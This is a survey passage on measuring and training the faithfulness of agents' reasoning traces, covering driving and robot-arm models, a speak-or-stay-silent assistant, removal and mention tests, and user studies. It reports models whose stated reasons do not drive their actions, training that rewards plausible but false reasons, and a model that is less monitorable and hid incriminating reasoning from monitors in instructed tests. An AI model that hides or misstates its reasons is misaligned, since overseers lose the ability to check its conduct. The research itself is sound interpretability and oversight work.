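*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tests whether a model's actions depend on the content of its reasoning trace, or whether the trace only restates what the camera image already determines. The researchers corrupted the traces of DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. As Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, the actions depended on which objects the trace named, but not on spatial terms or the order of the steps. A phrase such as "to the right of the bowl" may therefore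 look like part of the reason without affecting the movement.

Karnik and colleagues tried the reverse, replacing mistaken traces with correct ones. In one test, the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 was about to turn left. Its trace gave the green light for going straight as a reason to accelerate, but the left-turn arrow was yellow. With a corrected trace, the model slowed down, and the average error of its planned path fell from 8.83 metres to 2.02. In another test, DeepThinkVLA generated a trace stating that it was holding a box of cream cheese when it was still reaching for the box. Correcting the trace barely changed the model's movements.

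They then trained a separate model to detect when a trace was going wrong and steer the next words towards a correct one. Another language model judged whether the traces were correct:

| | Correct before | Correct after | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, whole traces | 75.9% | 90.0% | 30.4% fewer collisions in difficult scenes |
| DeepThinkVLA, claims about what it holds | 69.3% | 90.2% | success largely unchanged |
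| DeepThinkVLA, claims about what to do next | 68.8% | 85.9% | success largely unchanged |

DeepThinkVLA's traces became more accurate about the scene, which gives readers more reason to believe them. But the robot's success hardly changed, and Karnik and colleagues found that its actions responded only weakly to corrections. A trace can describe the scene correctly without determining the action, and models differ in whether their traces determine their actions.

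### Training a driver to be consistent

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tried to train faithfulness into a driving model. They first compared, on 200 scenes, a model from the Alpamayo family before and after reinforcement learning for accurate driving. The planned paths often improved even where the reasoning traces stayed the same or became worse, so better driving was not a sign of better reasons.

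One driving model writes a three-part trace before it outputs a path for the car. The trace describes the scene (z₁), justifies the manoeuvre (z₂), and names the manoeuvre, such as "turn right" (z₃). The paper that introduces the model defines faithfulness in two ways.

The mechanistic definition concerns what happens when someone overwrites part of the trace. If o is the observation and K the number of parts, a policy is mechanistically faithful when

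$$P\big(a \mid \text{do}(z_k \leftarrow z'),\ z_1,\dots,z_{k-1},\ o\big) = \sum_{z_{k+1},\dots,z_K} P(z_{k+1},\dots,z_K \mid z')\; P(a \mid z_K)$$

The term do(zₖ ← z′) means replacing part k with a different text, z′. The policy then writes the remaining parts from the new text and acts on the last one. The sum covers every way it could write those parts. The observation o doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so it can't influence the action except through the trace. If a developer overwrites "move right" with "stay", a mechanistically faithful frog stays, even if it can still see its usual reasons for moving.

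Taken literally, this definition is very strict. "Turn right" doesn't specify how sharply the road bends, so a driver acting on those words alone would struggle to stay on the road. Foutter and colleagues treat the definition as an ideal and say that checking it requires interventions that are generally impractical to train on.

The behavioural definition requires only that the parts fit together. It covers five pairs:

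- the observation and the scene description
- the scene description and the justification
- the justification and the manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the path
- the justification and the path

A trace passes if all five pairs are consistent. Under the researchers' assumptions, every mechanistically faithful policy passes, but so can a policy that ignores its trace. For example, the frog that always moves right from one spot would pass with the trace "A car is in front, I should avoid it, move right", because the description is consistent with both the scene and the move.

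To train on this definition, the researchers needed an automatic judge of consistency. A large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled example pairs and agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. They used its labels to train a smaller model, Pinocchio, which estimates the probability c(u, v) that two items u and v are consistent. The driving model then learns by reinforcement learning to maximise

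$$\mathbb{E}\left[ -\text{ADE}(a, a^\star) + \sum_{(u,v)} \lambda_{u,v} \log c(u,v) \right]$$

ADE is the average distance between the planned path a and the path a* that an expert drove, and each λ sets the weight of one pair. If Pinocchio gives all five pairs a probability of 0.9 and every λ is 1, the sum is −0.53. If a single contradiction lowers one pair's probability to 0.1, the sum falls to −2.72.

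The researchers tested the result on about 20,000 scenes from Germany after training on scenes from the United States:

| Training reward | Path error | All five pairs consistent |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Agreement with expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Accurate paths and Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Pinocchio scored 18 points higher on consistency than a model trained only for accurate paths, but was slightly less accurate. It scored only 3.9 points higher on consistency than the model trained to agree with expert reasoning. Gemini also scored this test, so a model trained on Gemini's judgments of consistency had an advantage.

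In a second test, the researchers edited hazards such as a falling cyclist into 66 scenes and counted how often a model both mentioned the hazard and changed its path accordingly. The Pinocchio-trained model did both 7.6% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. These percentages correspond to about five scenes and three scenes, though the paper presents the difference as a 1.6-fold improvement. In some failures, the planned path clearly contradicted the text. For example, the model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist, then planned to speed up.

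Adding a hazard changes the image, which is an input to both the trace and the action. The test can therefore show that a model responds to the hazard, but not that the trace caused the response. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that even a fully consistent model may compute its actions without using the trace.

### Correct reasons that may not be the agent's own

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied a simpler choice, in which an assistant follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right about 13% of the time, for one of five types of reason, such as correcting a factual error or defining a concept. The researchers used Qwen3-8B, a language model that can decide directly or after writing a trace.

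They trained it by reinforcement learning with two different rewards. The first paid only for correct decisions. The second added a bonus intended to encourage faithfulness:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{decision correct}]\,(1 + 0.3\,\text{dep})$$

The first factor is 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise. The value dep is 1 if shortening the trace changes the decision and 0 if it doesn't. A correct decision therefore earns 1.3 if shortening the trace would have changed it and 1 otherwise.

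Mendi and Bent then compared the type of reason stated in each trace with the correct type for that conversation. Agreement was 0.378 before training, 0.425 after training to make correct decisions, and 0.474 after training with the faithfulness bonus. They say, for several reasons, that the increase should not count as evidence of more faithful reasoning.

The correct type depends on the conversation, not on how the model decided. A model could therefore learn to name the correct type more often while deciding on some other basis, just as both frogs can correctly say that a car is in front.

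A probe, a small model trained to read information from a network's internal values, could find the stated reason after the network had written the trace. But the probe might have been picking up the text the network had just produced. Before the network wrote anything, there was little match between the stated and internal reasons.

The bonus was flawed because a model can earn it if its decision depends on having some text before it, whatever that text is about. Without a reasoning trace, Qwen3-8B speaks almost every time. Cutting its trace short pushes it back towards speaking, so the decision can change even if the missing words contained no relevant reason. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions. Training also didn't increase the dependence that the bonus was meant to reward.

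Repeating the training with different random seeds changed the results more than changing the reward did. The rise from 0.425 to 0.474 may therefore have little to do with the bonus.

The content of the traces still had a modest effect on decisions. Keeping the first half of a trace brought decisions closer to those made with the full trace than using filler did. Before the model started writing, probes could barely predict the decision beyond what the conversation's wording already revealed, but by the end they could predict it almost perfectly.

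### Rewarding how a trace looks

The bonus in *Why2Speak* was at least intended to measure whether the trace affected the decision. Developers may also reward traces for sounding sensible, fitting the scene or containing nothing objectionable. The total reward is then

$$R = r_{\text{task}}(a) + r_{\text{text}}(z)$$

Suppose the frog that always moves right from one spot sometimes writes "I'm in my usual spot, so I move right", which is true, and sometimes writes "A car is in front, so I move right". The move earns 10 points either way, but a judge of the text gives the first trace 1 point and the second 4. The totals are 11 and 14, so training makes the second trace more common. The frog still moves right for the old reason, but it states that reason less often.

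Pinocchio could have the same effect, because it scores whether the text fits the scene and the path but doesn't check what caused the path. A developer can limit this damage by keeping some traces out of the reward and testing them by intervention. Mendi and Bent relate the problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

The question also matters for large language models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before they answer. Mendi and Bent review earlier research on question answering, which found that models can follow a misleading cue without mentioning it, or reach the same answer after their reasoning is corrupted. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, is part of this research. A 2026 study by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso found that a model's internal values can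 encode the final answer before the reasoning begins.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning roughly that its reasoning reveals less to someone checking for misbehaviour. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI notes that its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so, and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often overall. The company doesn't attribute the decrease to rewards for how a trace looks, so the result isn't evidence that such rewards reduce monitorability. It does show that newer models don't automatically have more informative traces.

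### What a trace costs

All these designs require training the agent itself, whereas an explainer can be added to a finished agent. Some also need written reasons to learn from. Hu and Clune used a million machine-written demonstrations, and their main results required about ten graphics cards running for a week. Zawalski and colleagues spent seven days generating reasoning traces for more than 2.5 million recorded steps. HEX-RL needs no written reasons, but it needs a question-answering model trained on text games.

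Traces helped the robot arm and the grid agent perform better, but this isn't always the case. Mendi and Bent compared versions of Qwen3-8B using macro-F1, a score that gives speaking and silence equal weight and is 1 for perfect decisions:

| Version | Writes a trace | Macro-F1 | Missed chances to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | 0.096 | 3% |
| Original | yes | 0.536 | 58% |
| Trained on decisions only | no | 0.620 | 8% |
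| Trained with the faithfulness bonus | yes | 0.549 | 47% |

The original model decides sensibly only when it writes a reasoning trace, but the best version chooses actions without giving reasons. When that version had to write a trace, its score fell to 0.367. Adding a trace to inspect an agent may therefore change how the agent behaves.

Writing also takes time. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The robot arm of Zawalski and colleagues needs 7 tokens for a movement, but about 350 when it writes a trace first. They tried two ways to speed it up:

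| Method | Success | Speed gain |
|---|---|---|
| Write the full trace at every step | 63% | – |
| Keep the high-level parts for five steps | 72% | 24% |
| Run a second copy that updates the high-level parts | 65% | 40% |

The success rates come from only 25 trials, so the differences between them mean little. The second copy also doubles the computing power required. Reusing text can make the explanation out of date, because part of the trace may describe an earlier moment. A frog that kept "a car is in front" for five steps could still be giving that reason after the car had passed.

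Delays remain long on newer models. With Karnik and colleagues' correction method running, each step took about 2.3 seconds for the driving model and 4.4 seconds for the robot arm, on powerful graphics cards. *ThinkingVLA* (2026), which describes a robot model that reasons in both text and images, says the added delay is inherent to all such models. It proposes writing a trace only for complex or uncertain steps, which would leave the routine ones without a justification.

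*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) reports a way to avoid most of the delay by training a robot on traces but letting it skip them when it acts. The user then has no reasons to read. On real-robot tasks, skipping traces was about three times faster than writing them in full, though full traces still gave the best results. On simulated tasks, a robot that skipped its traces succeeded about 90% of the time, roughly as often as one that wrote them. Learning from traces can therefore improve an agent that doesn't write any when it acts, so better performance after such training is weak evidence that the agent relies on its traces.

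## Testing whether a justification is faithful and whether it helps people

A developer can test a justification regardless of whether it came from a template, a language model or the agent itself. Most tests measure faithfulness and need only the text, the state and action it refers to, and a way to rerun the policy on a changed state. Testing whether the text helps people requires a separate study with participants.

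### Why approval can't show faithfulness

People's ratings measure only how plausible a justification is, so Jacovi and Goldberg exclude them from tests of faithfulness. They also exclude comparisons with reference answers that people supply, because those answers reflect what people think the model should do.

They also reject better user performance as evidence that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that explains a model's output by highlighting random meaningful words in a text when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users who trust the output only when the highlights look sensible will make better decisions, although the highlights never show what the model used. A frog explainer could do the same by writing fluent sentences about randomly chosen cars after good moves and garbled sentences after bad ones.

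Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some inputs, so they recommend grading faithfulness by task and model, or by region of the input space. For the frog, a developer might report that the text passes in 90% of states with light traffic and 60% of states with heavy traffic.

Researchers cannot compare a justification with an agent's true reasons because nobody has a record of them. Instead, as *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) explains, they usually change a model's input and judge the explanation by how the output changes.

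### Removing the car that the text cites

Suppose a system often explains the frog's moves by citing a car in front. The developer can test that reason in five steps:

1. Collect 100 states in which the text cites the car in front and doesn't cite some other car on the road.
2. Run the policy again on each unchanged state to see how often its action varies by chance.
3. Remove the car in front, leave everything else alone, and record whether the action changes.
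4. Put that car back, remove the uncited car, and record the same thing.
5. Compare the two rates.

If the agent has a memory, the developer also has to reset it before each run. Here are some invented results for an agent whose action never varied in step 2:

| Car removed | Action changed |
|---|---|
| the cited car in front | 62 of 100 states |
| an uncited car | 55 of 100 states |

The 62 percent rate is weak evidence for the text because the action changes almost as often, 55 percent of the time, when the developer removes a car that the text leaves out. The agent may react to any change in the traffic, or the uncited car may matter nearly as much as the cited one. In either case, a reader learns little about which car mattered from knowing which one the text cites. The gap between the two rates, here 7 percentage points, is a measure of how much the reader learns. An explainer with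 rates of 40 and 5 percent would have much better evidence behind it, even though 40 is lower than 62, because its gap is 35 points.

The gap of 7 could also be chance. Only states where the two removals gave different results contribute to it. Suppose both removals changed the action in the same 45 states. Then removing only the cited car changed the action in 17 other states, and removing only the uncited car changed it in 10. If citations were unrelated to influence, a split at least that uneven would occur about 25% of the time. If the overlap were 55 states instead, the split would be 7 to 0, which would occur less than 2% of the time. The developer therefore needs each state's results, not just the totals.

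It also matters which action the agent switches to. "I moved right because a car was in front of me" suggests that the frog would move up if the car were gone. If it stays put instead, its action has changed, but not as the text implies.

Passing this test shows that the cited fact influences the action more than the uncited one does, but not that the text mentions everything important. A true justification can also fail the test. If a car and a fallen tree both block the way, removing the car may not stop the frog from moving right, because the tree is still there. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such tests assume that the parts of the input contribute independently. When either of two facts could be enough to cause the action, the developer should also remove both at once.

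Recording only the chosen action can hide a smaller effect. For a policy that gives each action a probability, the developer can measure the total change:

$$\text{shift} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left| p(a) - p'(a) \right|$$

Here p(a) is the probability of action a before the removal and p′(a) is its probability afterwards. If the probabilities of right, stay and up go from 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 to 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, the shift is 0.35, even though right is still the most likely move.

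### States that the agent never met

Removing an object can create a state unlike any in training, the same problem as with the stationary cars in *Freeway*. If every road in training had at least three cars, the frog's action might change on a road with two only because the scene is unfamiliar. That would raise both rates in the table. The developer can reduce the problem by moving a car to a position that occurs in the log instead of deleting it, or by making only changes the game itself could produce, as Atrey and colleagues did.

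With camera images, the editing software can also disturb the agent. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) measured this effect in models that answer questions about photographs. The researchers used an image editor to remove one object, such as a backpack, from each photograph. They then checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the object. As a control, they had the editor reproduce 500 photographs without removing anything. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave these results:

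| Order | Answer changed, object removed | Answer changed, nothing removed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, then explanation | 9.4% | 3.6% |
| Explanation, then answer | 13.8% | 8.0% |

In both rows, removing the object adds only 5.8 points. When the model explained first, reproducing the photograph alone changed 8.0% of its answers. A developer who tests a robot from camera images needs the reproduced photograph as a control, as well as the uncited object.

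### Mentioning everything is not faithful

The developer can also run the test in the other direction, by changing a fact, seeing whether the decision changes, and then checking whether the text mentions that fact. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) did this for language models by inserting words into their input. An explanation failed if it didn't mention an inserted word that had changed the output. In the worst case, the researchers found a failure for 59% of the examples. A trained editing model found more failures than random insertion did, so a low failure rate may only mean that the search missed failures.

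An explanation that repeats the entire input would never fail this test. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) therefore measures whether explanations mention influential facts more often than uninfluential ones. A simpler version comes from Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, who call it the phi-CCT:

$$\text{phi-CCT} = \text{corr}(M, I)$$

M is 1 if the text mentions the changed fact and 0 if it doesn't. I is 1 if the change altered the decision and 0 if it didn't. A score of 1 means that the text mentions exactly the facts that matter, and a score of 0 means that mentions and influence are unrelated. The road example has 200 removals, 100 of a cited car and 100 of an uncited one, so its score is

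$$\frac{62 \times 45 - 38 \times 55}{\sqrt{100 \times 100 \times 117 \times 83}} \approx 0.07$$

The explainer with rates of 40 and 5 would score 0.42.

Siegel and colleagues tested 75 language models and found that larger, more capable ones were consistently more faithful by their measures. They also found that their correlation score depends on how often changes to the input alter the model's decision. When few changes do, unnecessary mentions lower the score more than omissions do. A driving agent's scores on a quiet road therefore aren't comparable with its scores on a busy one.

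The photograph study used a related correlation, between whether an explanation mentioned something and how much removing it shifted the model's probabilities. Across eight models, the correlation averaged 0.30 and 0.26 on two datasets when the model answered first, and 0.20 and 0.13 when it explained first. Writing a reason before deciding didn't make the reason a better guide to what influenced the answer. A simpler pass-or-fail score averaged about 0.9 or higher in every condition, mainly because few removals changed the answer and only a changed answer could count as a failure.

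### Exchanging the policy

Another test keeps the scene and the explainer but replaces the policy with one that makes the same move for a different reason. In the road scene, the developer replaces the frog that responds to traffic with the frog that always moves right from that spot. If the explainer produces the same sentence for both, the sentence doesn't depend on the reason for the move. A generator trained on human explanations always fails this test.

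The developer first has to confirm that the two policies differ, for instance by removing the car and checking that only one frog changes its move. If the explainer passes the test, its text depends on something in the policy, but not necessarily on the reason for the action. An explainer that receives Q-values might change its wording whenever the numbers differ, even if both agents respond to the same car.

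This test is compatible with an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found in earlier research, though the two seem to conflict. The assumption is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so different explanations for two models that make the same decisions are evidence against the explainer. The assumption concerns models that agree on every input, and the two frogs act differently once the car is gone. If two policies agreed in every state anyone could create, no behavioural test could distinguish their reasons, and the developer would have to examine their networks.

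### From the text back to the action

In forward simulation, a person or a language model receives the state and the explanation and predicts the action. The developer should compare these predictions with ones made from the state alone, since anyone might guess that a frog facing a car will step aside. A stricter version provides only the explanation. In both versions, the developer has to delete phrases that reveal the action, such as "so I moved right".

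Success shows that the text contains enough information to identify the action, but the text can still give the wrong cause, as with the two frogs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same point about sentences that describe a network's internal state, and adds that changing the state and watching the model can expose a false claim.

The developer can also build new states from the text. If the text cites a car in front and a free space on the right, the developer creates many states that share those two facts and varies everything else. If the frog moves right in nearly all of them, the cited facts are enough to produce the move. If it often stays put when a truck is approaching, the text has omitted a fact that affects the move. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* includes a test of this kind for language models, but on one dataset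 the researchers could build new inputs from at most 4,487 of 10,000 examples. A developer can't build new states from an explanation such as "it seemed safest" because it cites no specific facts.

### Editing a reasoning trace

Siegel and colleagues distinguish explanatory faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects how the model decided, from causal faithfulness, which is whether the decision depends on the text. Only text written before the decision can be causally faithful. Researchers can test whether it is by editing the text and checking whether the decision changes.

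*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes such a test on agents that choose moves on a grid. The researchers cut off the agent's reasoning at 240 points, added one sentence each time, and made the agent choose immediately. The sentence either said the agent's second choice was correct, supported its first choice, or was neutral and named no action. The supporting sentence raised the average probability of the first choice from 0.757 to 0.989. The neutral sentence changed the preferred action in 9.6% of cases, so a developer who tested only the sentence favoring the second choice would attribute some changes to its content that any added sentence could cause.

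The opposing sentence had less effect when it was placed later in the trace. An edit near the end can therefore make a trace look irrelevant even though its earlier sentences shaped the decision. Naming the correct move is also close to giving an instruction. An agent that obeys it must be using its trace, but the reasons it originally wrote may have had no effect. For the frog, replacing "a car is in front" with "the way ahead is clear", without recommending a move, is more informative. Neutral filler of the same length, which Mendi and Bent used, is a suitable control.

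### How often a surrogate agrees

If the text comes from a surrogate policy such as a decision tree, the developer can count how often the surrogate picks the same action as the agent. Low agreement means the text describes some other policy. High agreement can be misleading when one action is very common. Suppose the frog goes up in 700 of 1,000 states, and the tree predicts all of those moves but only half of the 300 sideways moves and pauses, which people are most likely to ask about. Overall agreement is still 85%. The developer should therefore report agreement for each action. The test should also include states with cars removed, where a tree that relies on the wrong fact is more likely to fail.

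*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) ranked language models' explanations with two measures of faithfulness and found that such measures can disagree substantially. One way to check a test is to run it on text that is bound to be unfaithful. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) produced such text by withholding most of the explainer's input, on the principle that a good measure should score such text lower. For the frog, the developer could generate explanations from the action alone. If these pass the test as often as the real explanations, the test isn't measuring faithfulness.

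### Training a model to mention what influenced it

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turned the mention test into a reward. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to choose whether he did it to be helpful or to take credit. The researchers insert the word "secretly". If the model's answer switches from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention that word. The reward is

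$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M = I \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with M and I as before. The model earns the reward by mentioning an influential word or leaving out an uninfluential one. In half of the training examples the word was influential, so a model that always or never mentioned it would earn only 0.5 on average. At each step, the model wrote 16 explanations for the same question, and training made the ones that earned more than the others more likely.

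Cheah and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B using either random words or biased hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". With random words, the phi-CCT rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. With biased hints, they report 0.664 and 0.607, but they give exactly the same figures for a different method, so the random-word results are safer to rely on.

That other method trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. The models learned to do this, with correlations of 0.537 and 0.552 for random words, but they still left the influential words out of their explanations, so they seem to need separate training to detect an influence and to disclose it.

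Learning to mention one kind of influence hardly transferred to other kinds. Llama3.1-8B scored 0.178 on biased hints after training on random words. Training it on biased hints didn't transfer to random words, and training Qwen3-8B on random words didn't transfer to biased hints. An explainer for the frog that is trained to mention influential cars may therefore not mention an influential score display.

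Cheah and colleagues looked for signs that the models were exploiting the reward. The explanations didn't copy more of the question, but they became shorter, especially when they left out the inserted word. A more serious weakness is that the researchers labelled words as influential only once, before training. Training may have changed the models' decisions and made those labels outdated. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from decisions shifting towards the old labels rather than from better disclosure.

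### From one question to many steps

The models in this study answered one question at a time, whereas an agent's first action changes every state that follows. If removing a car makes the frog go up instead of right, its next ten moves will also differ, mostly because it is in a new position. The developer can still apply the reward to single moves by restoring the state and memory and comparing only the next action. Testing a reason that refers to a plan, such as "I moved right to reach the gap in the next lane", requires comparing whole runs, and many of them if the traffic is random.

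The models also explained their decisions after making them, so the results don't show whether the same reward would improve a trace written before an action. An explainer for a finished policy is closer to what was tested. Its labels also wouldn't become outdated, because the policy stays the same while the explainer learns. But a separate explainer has no access to the policy's computation, so it would have to learn from examples which facts matter and might guess wrongly in unfamiliar states.

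Some language-model agents also store records of earlier attempts and read them before acting, so these records may influence what they do. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) tests whether agents use the records by deleting their content but keeping the line that introduces them. If an agent does equally well without the content, it wasn't using it, and "I did this because it worked last time" would be a false justification.

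### Liking, trusting, predicting and finding faults

A faithful text can still be useless to its readers, and an unfaithful one can please them. User studies measure at least four different things:

| Measure | What participants do |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | rate how good the explanation is |
| Trust | say whether they would rely on the agent |
| Prediction | say what the agent will do in a new state |
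| Fault detection | say whether the agent is faulty, and what is wrong |

Predictions and fault reports, unlike satisfaction, can be checked against correct answers. More trust is an improvement only if the agent is trustworthy. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) adds another checkable measure, how well people perform a task themselves after reading rationales.

The coffee-making study in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* measured fault detection and satisfaction separately. Participants with explanations identified the cause of the failure 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for those without, and were significantly more satisfied. But when the change was the removal of an object the agent didn't need, only 27.0% of the group with explanations identified it, compared with 3.0% of the other group. The satisfaction ratings alone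 would not have shown that most people with explanations missed this change.

### Numbers that nobody could read

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, studied how a background in AI affects trust. They compared the same three kinds of robot as *Rationalization*, which give reasons in words, state only their action, or display Q-values as unlabeled numbers. The robots again made identical moves, so their performance gave no reason to trust one more than another.

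The participants were 96 students from a university AI course and 83 online workers with no knowledge of programming or AI. They ranked the robots on five questions. Three of the results were:

| Question | AI students | No AI background |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the robot | reasons first; statements and numbers level | reasons and statements level; numbers last |
| Understandability | reasons, then statements, then numbers | reasons and statements level; numbers last |
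| Intelligence | reasons, then numbers, then statements | no clear order |

"Level" means the difference wasn't significant. The AI students found the numbers harder to understand than the bare statements but ranked the robot that displayed them as more intelligent. Many assumed an algorithm must have produced the numbers and expected to use them for debugging. But the numbers were Q-values, which contain no reasons, and the display didn't show which value belonged to which action.

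Some people without an AI background also saw intelligence in the numbers, but for the opposite reason. One participant judged the robot intelligent "because I could not understand" its output. This group also found unexpected value in the statements that announced an action without giving a reason. A robot that said "I will move right" and then did so seemed consistent and confident to them.

Participants had to rank the robots without ties, so the results don't show how much they trusted any of them or whether they would have let one act. The groups also came from different places, which may explain part of the difference between them. Still, the students read too much into the display despite their technical training. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) points out that these Q-values were genuine, but that a dishonest designer could manipulate the numbers to win trust.

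Ehsan and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations that contained no justification still led people to trust an AI system. Wrong explanations can also be hard to spot, as were the ones the language model made up in the search-and-rescue task. Jacovi and Goldberg cite work showing that even experts trust explanations more than the evidence warrants.

### What a sound user study needs

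The most important thing to add to most studies would be a control group that reads deliberately unfaithful justifications. These should match the real ones in length, fluency and detail but give reasons that the policy didn't use. The developer can produce them by running the explainer on a different policy, keeping the sentences that fit the scene, and using the removal test to confirm that the original policy didn't use the reasons given.

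The study also needs faulty agents. Suppose participants decide whether to let an agent continue, and half of the agents have a hidden fault. The results might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Text | Good agents accepted | Faulty agents accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% |
| Faithful | 85% | 25% |
| Unfaithful | 85% | 80% |

If the test included only good agents, faithful and unfaithful text would look equally helpful. Including faulty agents shows that people accept almost everything when they read the unfaithful text, while the faithful text helps them tell good agents from faulty ones. The developer also needs the unfaithful text as a comparison, to find out whether the content of the explanations helped or whether any fluent paragraph would have done as well.

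Several other choices affect what a study can show:

- The moves should come from the trained agent, not from human players as in the *Frogger* rating study by Ehsan and colleagues.
- A third control group should read text that only states the action, to separate the effect of a reason from the effect of having something to read.
- Prediction questions should use new states in which the faithful and unfaithful texts imply different actions. For the two frogs, that means a road with no car in front.
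- Participants should make their predictions and look for faults before they rate the text, so that their ratings don't influence their answers.
- The researchers should record each participant's AI background and report results separately for the people who will actually use the system.

Even with all these controls, good results from users don't prove that a text is faithful, as the example of the highlighted punctuation marks shows. The developer still has to run the removal test on the same sentences the participants read.
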